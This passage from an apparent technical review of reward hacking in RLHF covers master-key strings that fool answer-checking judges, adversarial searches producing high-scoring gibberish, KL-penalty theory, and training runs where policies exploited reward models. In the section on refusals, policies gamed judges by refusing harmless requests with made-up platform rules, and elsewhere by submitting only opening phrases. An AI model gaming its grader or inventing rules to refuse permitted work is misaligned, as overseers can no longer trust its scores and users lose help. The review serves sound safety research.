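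The results were still mixed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings. xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model trained to check answers, accepted each of them on at most 0.4% of problems. But R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted `{` on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The Qwen3.6 result is encouraging, but it comes from only one recent model, and the study doesn't include newer closed models.

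Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which both studies tested, accepted "Thought process:" on 24% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test and on 86% of problems in the later one. The problems differ, but the prompts probably matter more. In the earlier study, switching to a reasoning prompt with majority voting raised the rate on MATH from 24% to 58%. These rates therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt should run the test again.

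Judges that give a score or a label directly may be less vulnerable to such strings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which verifiers that write out their verdicts were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that classify answers directly resisted them well. This result does not cover longer text found by a search, which has fooled several scalar models.

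### Reworded and corrupted solutions

A test of a process reward model can change a single step or the question and check whether the reward changes. Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench, a test of this kind, from an existing set of mathematical solutions. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit. Four keep the reasoning intact by rephrasing, lengthening, shortening or reordering within a step. The other four should affect the reward because they replace the question with an unrelated one, change its numbers, remove it, or add an unfounded assumption to the solution. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected pairs whose reward changed by more than 0.5.

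They ran the test on the 7B versions of the Skywork and Qwen process reward models. The appendix gives these average changes in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The four rewordings | −0.02 to −0.04 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
| Unrelated question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| New numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Unfounded assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |

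Rewording barely changed either model's rewards. The results for unrelated questions are less clear because the main text contradicts the table. In the text, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's model reliably penalises an unrelated question, with changes peaking near −0.8, while Qwen's model mostly leaves the reward high. In the table, however, Qwen's model has the larger average drop.

The two accounts of Skywork's model can't both be right. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for its score changes, so a drop of 0.8 would be 2.4 standard deviations beyond the average. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most $1/(1+2.4^2)$ of the solutions, or about 15%, could have fallen that far, which is too few to call the drop reliable. The description of Qwen's model is also a little surprising, since a model whose scores change strongly when the question's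 numbers change evidently uses the question. A mislabelled plot or table could explain the conflict. On either account, at least one of the models often failed to penalise a solution to the wrong problem.

The figures for unfounded assumptions agree better. The main text describes two clusters of results for Qwen's model, one near −1 and one near 0, which fits an average of −0.78. If every reward had fallen either by 1 or not at all, the model would have caught 78% of the assumptions and missed 22%. Skywork's model reacted much less. Some of that difference may come from lower starting rewards, because a solution that starts at 0.3 can't lose more than 0.3.

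How large the drop should be is also debatable. In the published example, the edit adds a sentence to a solution about remainders, assuming that two numbers are greater than 20. The assumption is unjustified, but it might not affect the rest of the calculation. Pairing the solution with an unrelated question is a cleaner test because it makes the whole solution irrelevant.

### Legal answers with one hidden fault

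RewardHackBench uses more realistic bad answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced it along with a method for editing a reward model's final layer. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a faulty one, covering 13 patterns of fault. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure. Three law students then reviewed the pairs. The remaining 419 pairs come from a harder part of RewardBench.

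The researchers tested eight scalar reward models on 967 of the pairs. Overall, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. The table shows six of the patterns, with averages that weight each model equally.

| Fault | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes necessary caveats | 60% | 21% (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) | 77% (InternLM2-20B) |
| Omits part of a legal test | 62% | 46% (InternLM2-1.8B) | 79% (Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B) |
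| Polished, but ignores the instruction | 66% | 43% (RM-Mistral-7B) | 87% (InternLM2-20B) |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 67% | 45% (RM-Mistral-7B) | 90% (Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Cites made-up sources | 77% | 34% (Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B) | 98% (InternLM2-20B) |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 97% | 87% (InternLM2-1.8B) | 100% (six models) |

Of the faults, removing words such as "likely" and "generally" was the most effective on average. On GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the overconfident answer won 55 of 70 pairs, far too many to be chance. The people or models that labelled its training data may have preferred confident answers, though the study doesn't test this. By contrast, a 46% win rate on 70 pairs is indistinguishable from guessing.

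The models were much better at detecting a reversed burden of proof than a missing element or caveat. A reversed burden puts a false statement in the answer, while an omission can be detected only by comparing the answer with what it should have included.

Some pairs may be easier than their labels suggest. In the published example of a made-up source, a tenant asks about defences against eviction and the procedural steps to take. The faulty answer cites a Pennsylvania court decision and a California statute, although the question doesn't name a state. It also omits most of the procedural advice, including filing a response with the court and attending hearings. A reward model could prefer the good answer only because it is more complete, so the 77% may overstate how well these models detect dubious citations.

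### From a fixed list to a search

A failure on a fixed test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 if a bad response $y$ fools the reward model on prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. For any response $y_0$ on a fixed list $F$, and $n$ prompts,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(x,y_0)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{y\in F} s(x,y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{y} s(x,y)$$

The last maximum covers every possible bad response. On MATH, the ten master keys fooled Claude 4 Sonnet 25.6% of the time on average, but an attacker who always submitted a blank would have succeeded on 57.7% of problems. Trying several keys on each problem would work at least as often. The bound applies to a deliberate attacker and does not measure how often a judge misjudges ordinary answers. It also requires the responses to be truly bad, which is certain for a blank but less so for a paraphrase. Wu and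 colleagues also call their results a lower bound, but because some edits changed the rewards a lot without changing the ranking, which could destabilise training.

Passing a fixed test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because small changes in wording can matter a lot. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of GSM8K problems but "The solution" on only 7.6%. Zhao and colleagues looked up sentences similar to a known key and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on 50.0%. A test with only "The solution" would have made GPT-4o look fairly safe.

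A search can find far more failures than a fixed list of edits. On Skywork's Llama-based 8B model, random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers, but TOMPA's shuffled tokens always did. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the faulty response in only 17% of RewardHackBench pairs. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, however, repeated word swaps made 90% of rejected responses outscore the chosen one. The prompts differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Language-model judges show a similar gap. Gupta and Joshi report that a search through judges' own likely outputs found tokens that caused false positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

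A fixed test also doesn't reflect how a policy's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Conversely, a fault that looks serious in a fixed test may never come up. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from a small Qwen model before training, and only 19 fell into any of their 14 families of worthless answers.

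## What theory says about a KL penalty as protection

Worthless answers are rare before training, but reinforcement learning can make one common if the reward model overrates it. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. How well it works depends mainly on how much the reward model overrates the answer and how improbable the answer was before training.

### The optimal policy

If training worked perfectly, it would produce the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

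$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels when one response is compared with another, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, sets out:

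$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

So $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a response's improbability, measured in nats. Each nat divides a probability by about 2.7, and one extra point of reward offsets $1/\beta$ nats. That point makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $\beta$ is 1, and about 485 million times as likely (20 nats) when $\beta$ is 0.05. The same formula works for groups of responses with similar scores, using each group's total probability.

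The formula treats deserved and undeserved reward the same way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) says the penalty limits how much the policy changes, "not the direction of that change".

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as a sum, $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error. Its results depend on how quickly large errors become rare, which is determined by the tail of the error distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal and Student's t distributions have heavy ones.

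Their first theorem covers heavy-tailed rewards. For any average reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches that average within the budget. It behaves like the starting policy almost all the time and very occasionally writes something with an enormous reward. To raise the average by about $c$, it is enough to raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, which costs roughly

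$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

nats. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ in one case and $e^{-t}$ in the other, and the aim is to raise the average by at least 10.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

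With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the policy relies on rarer and larger rewards, but it stays near 10 nats with the light tail.

If utility has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting policy can't have much higher utility. The reward can therefore grow without limit while utility doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

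The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, which might still improve utility. To show that the failure is possible, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training algorithm adjusted the penalty to keep the KL near a target, but the reward still passed a billion and the text filled up with "the".

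The paper's result for light tails is more encouraging. If utility and error are independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit. The last step of the paper's proof assumes that the limit is infinite without showing it, but for normal distributions the result follows directly from the optimal policy. The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so the policy favours high utility exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. Average utility rises by $\mathrm{Var}(V)/\beta$ and average error by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/\beta$. If utility has twice the standard deviation of the error, four fifths of any gain in average reward is a gain in utility.

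The tails of the error distribution matter in the same way for best-of-N selection. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, utility kept rising up to 65,536 samples when the error was normal. With lognormal or Student's t errors, utility usually peaked at around 100 or 1,000 samples and then declined.

### When the error depends on quality

Independence means that the quality of a response gives no information about the error in its score. The known faults of open reward models violate this, because the errors are especially large on some very bad responses, such as gibberish and responses that just repeat the prompt.

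Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and utility are probably not independent in practice, and they give a counterexample in which utility follows a standard normal distribution. When utility is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility, yet a reward above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response.

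The paper states that average utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because within the noisy range a better response is still more likely to clear the threshold. The paper's point still holds, because utility levels off at a modest value, whereas under independence it would have grown without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and studies two cases. In the first, utility and error are jointly normal, and utility keeps rising under optimization if it varies more than the error. This is only partly reassuring, because joint normality forces reward and utility to have the same linear relationship everywhere, which rules out a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text and badly wrong on strange text.

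In their second case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when utility is low, so optimization drives utility to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call harmful optimization of this kind the strong form of Goodhart's law, as opposed to the weak form, in which further optimization is useless but not harmful.

More recent guarantees still rely on light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds that allow some error in the reward, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

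### A search for heavy tails in Starling-7B

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. On random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were roughly normally distributed, while the distribution of Starling's scores was ambiguous. Starling's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. This test is more relevant because a policy starts out writing text like those responses.

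A sample of 16,000 will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, or about 10 nats. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring text with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of GCG. They ran it for 1,000 rounds on 133 tokens. The best string scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama-2-7B-Chat. That is about 10.1 nats per token, only slightly below the 10.4 nats for a token picked at random from Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary.

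The paper then considers a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2. Its KL cost is

$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.70, which would make the result negative, but its answer of 13.35 is correct. It also subtracts a base reward of 0.3329 from 2.2377, takes 1% and reports a reward gain of 0.0257, but this calculation gives 0.0190. The reported gain would be right if the base reward were −0.3329, so the paper probably omitted a minus sign.

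With either figure, the penalty outweighs the gain unless $\beta$ is below about 0.002. A policy could have the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats by writing only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, those responses would all score more than 4.6 standard deviations above the average.

The calculation shows that a KL penalty would easily deter a policy from producing this particular string. It is weaker evidence about Starling as a whole, because a stronger search might find strings with much higher scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

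### What gibberish costs

TOMPA, the reinforcement learning attack by Zhang and colleagues, did reach much higher scores on another model, about 26 points above GPT-5's answers. The paper doesn't calculate how much KL divergence from the starting policy such text would require in ordinary RLHF. If each token adds 10 nats, as in the Starling string, a response of 2,048 tokens would require roughly 20,480 nats. Good answers as a group require almost none, because a competent starting policy already writes them most of the time.

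| $\beta$ | What 26 points make up for | Log-odds of gibberish against good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 520 nats | −19,960 |
| 0.01 | 2,600 nats | −17,880 |
| 0.002 | 13,000 nats | −7,480 |
| 0.001 | 26,000 nats | +5,520 |

TOMPA's gibberish stays negligible until $\beta$ falls to about 0.0013. It requires almost 800 nats per point of extra reward, compared with about 520 for the Starling string, so suppressing it doesn't take a stronger penalty, despite its much higher score. But some developers may use penalties this weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested weights from 0.001 to 0.1, which includes this threshold.

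The estimate probably overstates the KL divergence, because TOMPA's output is repetitive. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that a language model gives even a sentence of random tokens a probability near one after enough repetitions. If the first 200 tokens contribute 10 nats each and the rest contribute 0.1 each, the total falls to about 2,200 nats and the threshold rises to 0.012.

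The estimate also assumes a single gibberish string, though many similar strings might score equally well. If any of ten tokens would work at each position, the KL divergence needed to produce strings from this group is 2.3 nats lower per token. That raises the threshold only to about 0.0016.

Real training also doesn't reach the optimal policy. This helps to keep out gibberish, because a policy can't reinforce text it never samples, even if the formula gives that text a high probability. But if the penalty is poorly estimated, training could gradually lead to strange text to which the formula gives negligible probability. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that developers estimate the KL term from samples and often clip it. Clipping reduces noise, but it also limits the penalty on extremely improbable text.

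Some developers use no KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two reasoning-training recipes that omit it, one of which uses rule-based rewards. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. With an open reward model, the only remaining protection would be the difficulty of finding that text.

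### Readable faults are cheap

The KL penalty gives much less protection against a fault that the starting policy already shows occasionally. Suppose the starting policy repeats the prompt once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores these repeats 2 points above good answers. Switching entirely to repeats adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence, but with $\beta$ at 0.05 the extra reward offsets 40 nats. The optimal policy would favour repeats over good answers by more than 20 trillion to one. $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.22 to prevent this, which is more than 150 times the threshold for the gibberish.

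Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that simple bad behaviour in general incurs only a small KL penalty. Their theorem assumes that the starting policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator assigns a meaningful probability to those people doing something simple and new, because its training data doesn't rule that out. A policy can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator small, even if the people would never behave that way. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented situations keep arising.

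An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, illustrates the idea. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, with empty replies counted as neutral. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also went silent. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, since continuing a silence adds little. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the teacher played by the original model in 88.7% of comparisons.

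The experiment used one small environment, and no real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Still, it shows why an average KL per token can be misleading. A total KL of 20 nats averaged less than 0.1 nats per token, but it was enough for a complete change in behaviour.

A stronger penalty would also block improvements. In an experiment with a faulty automatic checker, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that raising the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty held the policy close to a worse starting model. Weaker penalties may do too little, since *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight it tested.

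### Penalties other than KL

A KL penalty is small for such faults because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, grows with the ratio itself. If the starting policy repeats the prompt once in 10,000 responses and the trained policy does so every time, the KL divergence is 9.2 and $\chi^2$ is 9,999.

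Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this penalty that requires neither independence nor light tails. If reward and utility have a correlation of $\rho$ on the starting policy's responses, then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta V$ and $\Delta R$ are the changes in average utility and reward, and $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_R$ are their standard deviations at the start.

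The guarantee covers only mild optimization. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and rewards are normally distributed. A policy that writes only the better-scoring half of the starting policy's responses has a $\chi^2$ of 1 and is guaranteed to improve utility by at least 0.25 standard deviations. A policy that writes only the top tenth has a $\chi^2$ of 9, which puts the bound slightly below zero, so utility may well still improve but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

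The practical advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL in RLHF is also unclear. At each penalty's best setting, Laidlaw and colleagues measured a true reward of 16.94 for $\chi^2$ and 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Both penalties may fail against some faults. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested related penalties in four simple grid environments. In one, no penalty weight in any of ten runs ranked the intended behaviour above both the hack and the unchanged policy.

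Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL and a version of $\chi^2$. Its order $\alpha$ determines how heavily it penalises large increases in probability. Under a fixed budget with $\alpha$ above 1, the optimal policy is usually

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\big(r(x,y)-t,\,0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

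where the budget determines the threshold $t$. The exponential has gone, so a high reward has much less influence. Take $\alpha = 2$ and $t = 10$, with good answers scoring 17 and repeated prompts 19. The repeats become only 9/7 times as common relative to good answers, rising from one in 10,000 to about one in 7,800. An equally rare but excellent answer with a score of 19 would gain just as little. A looser budget would allow larger changes, but once $t$ reached 17 the good answers would disappear and only the repeats would remain.

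The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the reward can rise, even for some heavy-tailed reward distributions. The proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as those of Student's t-distribution, and limiting the reward doesn't guarantee any gain in utility.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran TOMPA against Skywork's Llama-based 8B model with each kind of penalty. Under KL, the target's reward kept rising while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties, both scores rose and levelled off. But the researchers used the same penalty weight throughout, and a Rényi divergence with $\alpha$ above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

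The experiment also doesn't test whether a KL penalty keeps gibberish out of ordinary RLHF. The penalty applies to the tokens that the policy writes, before TOMPA's mapping turns them into gibberish. The reward model can therefore receive extremely improbable text even when the KL penalty is very small.

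## What happens when a policy is trained against an open reward model

Policies trained in the ordinary way learn to exploit some of the same faults that attackers find. In published runs, policies have learned to submit an empty opening sentence, to refuse harmless requests and to write mathematics that only looks convincing. None of the policies described below learned to write gibberish like TOMPA's. Some runs against reward models with known faults went well.

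### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against the smaller ones and measured the results with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly follows

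$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from the starting policy. The curve peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. A developer needs gold scores to locate that point, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to them. Larger reward models and more preference data reduce the problem, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes in its account of the same study. A KL penalty raised the smaller model's score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score there. In that experiment, then, the penalty did little that stopping earlier wouldn't have done.

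Recent runs show the same curve with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose from about 60% to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

These curves show that quality declines, but an average can't show whether the policy has become slightly worse everywhere or has found one trick.

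### Two runs against process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, and nothing in the training checked the final answers.

With Skywork's 1.5B reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on AIME never passed 4%, or about one of the contest's 30 problems a year. The flat accuracy is weak evidence that the policy learned nothing from the reward model, because a policy this small would solve few AIME problems under any reward, and the paper doesn't compare it with a policy rewarded for correct answers. The high reward is better evidence of a fault. The reward model is supposed to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and its estimates rose above 80% for a policy that succeeded at most 4% of the time.

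To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to problems from the 2025 contest and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The original policy had an average reward of 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy had 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions reduced their reward to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

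$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

This figure may be slightly too high, because rewording can lower the reward of any solution. In the paper's fixed tests on Skywork's 7B model, rewording lowered the reward by 0.02 on average. If the drop were the same here, the share would fall to 38%. The 57% that survived the rewording doesn't necessarily reflect better mathematics, because the policy's reasoning was still mostly wrong, and elaborate wrong reasoning can keep its reward when paraphrased.

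The run against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached the maximum reward within 100 steps, is easier to interpret. Accuracy fell to zero because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's model is built to detect the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no mathematics that could be wrong. The policy's small size doesn't account for the zero accuracy, since the sentence wouldn't solve any problem even if a larger model wrote it. Unlike the gradient search that had failed on this reward model, the policy could leave out the solution.

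### A policy that stopped after the opening words

Zhao and colleagues discovered their master keys when a training run collapsed in a similar way. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checking each response against a reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence rose sharply.

The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. The run included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.01 was far too low to prevent such short, ordinary responses.

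An attempt to solve the problem earns the reward only when its answer is right, and a 7B model is often wrong. A response that consists only of an opening phrase, if the judge accepts it nine times out of ten, can therefore earn more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. This behavior is also easy to learn because many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase, so the policy only has to stop writing after it.

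This may be why the policies in the two studies ended up with almost the same sentence, although one was trained against a process reward model and the other against a generative one. Shared training data could also have contributed, since all four models come from the Qwen2.5 family.

In other runs, policies have exploited different features of ordinary text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

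### Refusals that fooled the gold judge

In the most worrying case, the gold judge missed the problem too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. The study trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

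Some of the judges gave a score directly. Most policies trained against these eventually earned the maximum score from them, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

Other judges had learned to reason before scoring, by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges earned high scores from the gold judge as well. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

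The researchers read the outputs of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to refuse. When asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

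The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2, a public benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The refusing policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a policy trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers used similar tricks to score 86.2% there.

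The researchers made these judges for the experiment, so the result doesn't measure a fault in any released reward model. But it shows that an 8B policy can find, by chance, an attack that works on much stronger judges it never trained against.

### Runs that mostly went well

The overtrained policy that Bukharin and colleagues used as a baseline is counterevidence. In the synthetic experiment, they trained it for 150 steps, although quality had peaked at step 50. Only about 8% of its responses met the loose criterion for an attack, and its answers were often still good.

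After 240 steps of training, human annotators confirmed 18% to 24% of the policy's attacks on released reward models. This range probably overstates the harm from overtraining, because even a good policy sometimes writes a worse answer that happens to score higher, and the paper gives no figure for a policy that stopped training at the right time. The same annotators confirmed 13% to 20% of attacks from TextFooler, which swaps synonyms and barely changes an answer. With about 50 samples per method, the two ranges are statistically indistinguishable.

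*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic case, in which Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter language model using only public data and open-source components. For RLHF they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had scored TOMPA's gibberish above GPT-5's answers more than 90% of the time.

The run didn't lead to gibberish. These are the results at iteration 29, the version that Amazon kept:

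| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

A policy that had switched to strings of code fragments couldn't have kept its mathematics scores. The gains on Arena-Hard are weaker evidence of better answers, because a language model grades the responses and the refusing policy scored even higher on the benchmark's creative-writing questions.

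Chang and colleagues ran RLHF as the last of eight training stages to limit how long the policy could exploit a faulty reward, and they chose prompts that the reward model could judge. When they trained on an unfiltered set of public chat prompts, coding and instruction-following got worse. With a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed these declines. They also found that the reward model couldn't reliably assess prompts with complex constraints or tasks for agents.

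As a precaution, the training penalised overlong responses, but only when the raw reward was positive. This cutoff is arbitrary because a Bradley-Terry model's scores have no meaningful zero.

### Which faults does training find?

The contrast between Amazon's run and TOMPA's success on the same reward model fits the earlier argument about KL divergence, because a policy already writes openers, refusals and apologies occasionally but does not write long gibberish.

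Training length probably matters too. Bukharin and colleagues stopped their overtraining runs at 150 or 240 steps, while the refusals became successful only after 700 or more. Steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but a longer run could have produced something worse.

The task may also matter. In the runs that ended in empty openers, the policy often answered the questions incorrectly, so trying to answer them brought little reward. Amazon's policy was already good at ordinary conversation and could raise its reward by giving better answers. This explanation is a conjecture, since no study has varied question difficulty while keeping the reward model fixed.

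### A high benchmark score doesn't mean a safe reward

The experiment with Qwen3 judges shows most directly that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts what a policy will do to earn reward. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 would be perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement | Did the gold judge's scores reveal reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
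| 14B, scores directly, given a list of criteria | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | No |
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons without imitation | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 4B, reasons without imitation | 85.1 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to obvious reward hacking. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement but produced very different policies. A "No" does not rule out problems either, since the policy trained against the 4B judge in the fifth row produced the fake refusals.

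The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on generative reward models. Those that reason before answering did better on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to train policies.

For each of the 17 reward models in their RLHF experiments, Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from any point in training, so their results don't show the decline. This is a sensible way to measure how much a reward model can help, but two reward models with the same peak could differ greatly in how quickly the policy's quality falls afterwards. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own base model and data, instead of downloading the model itself.

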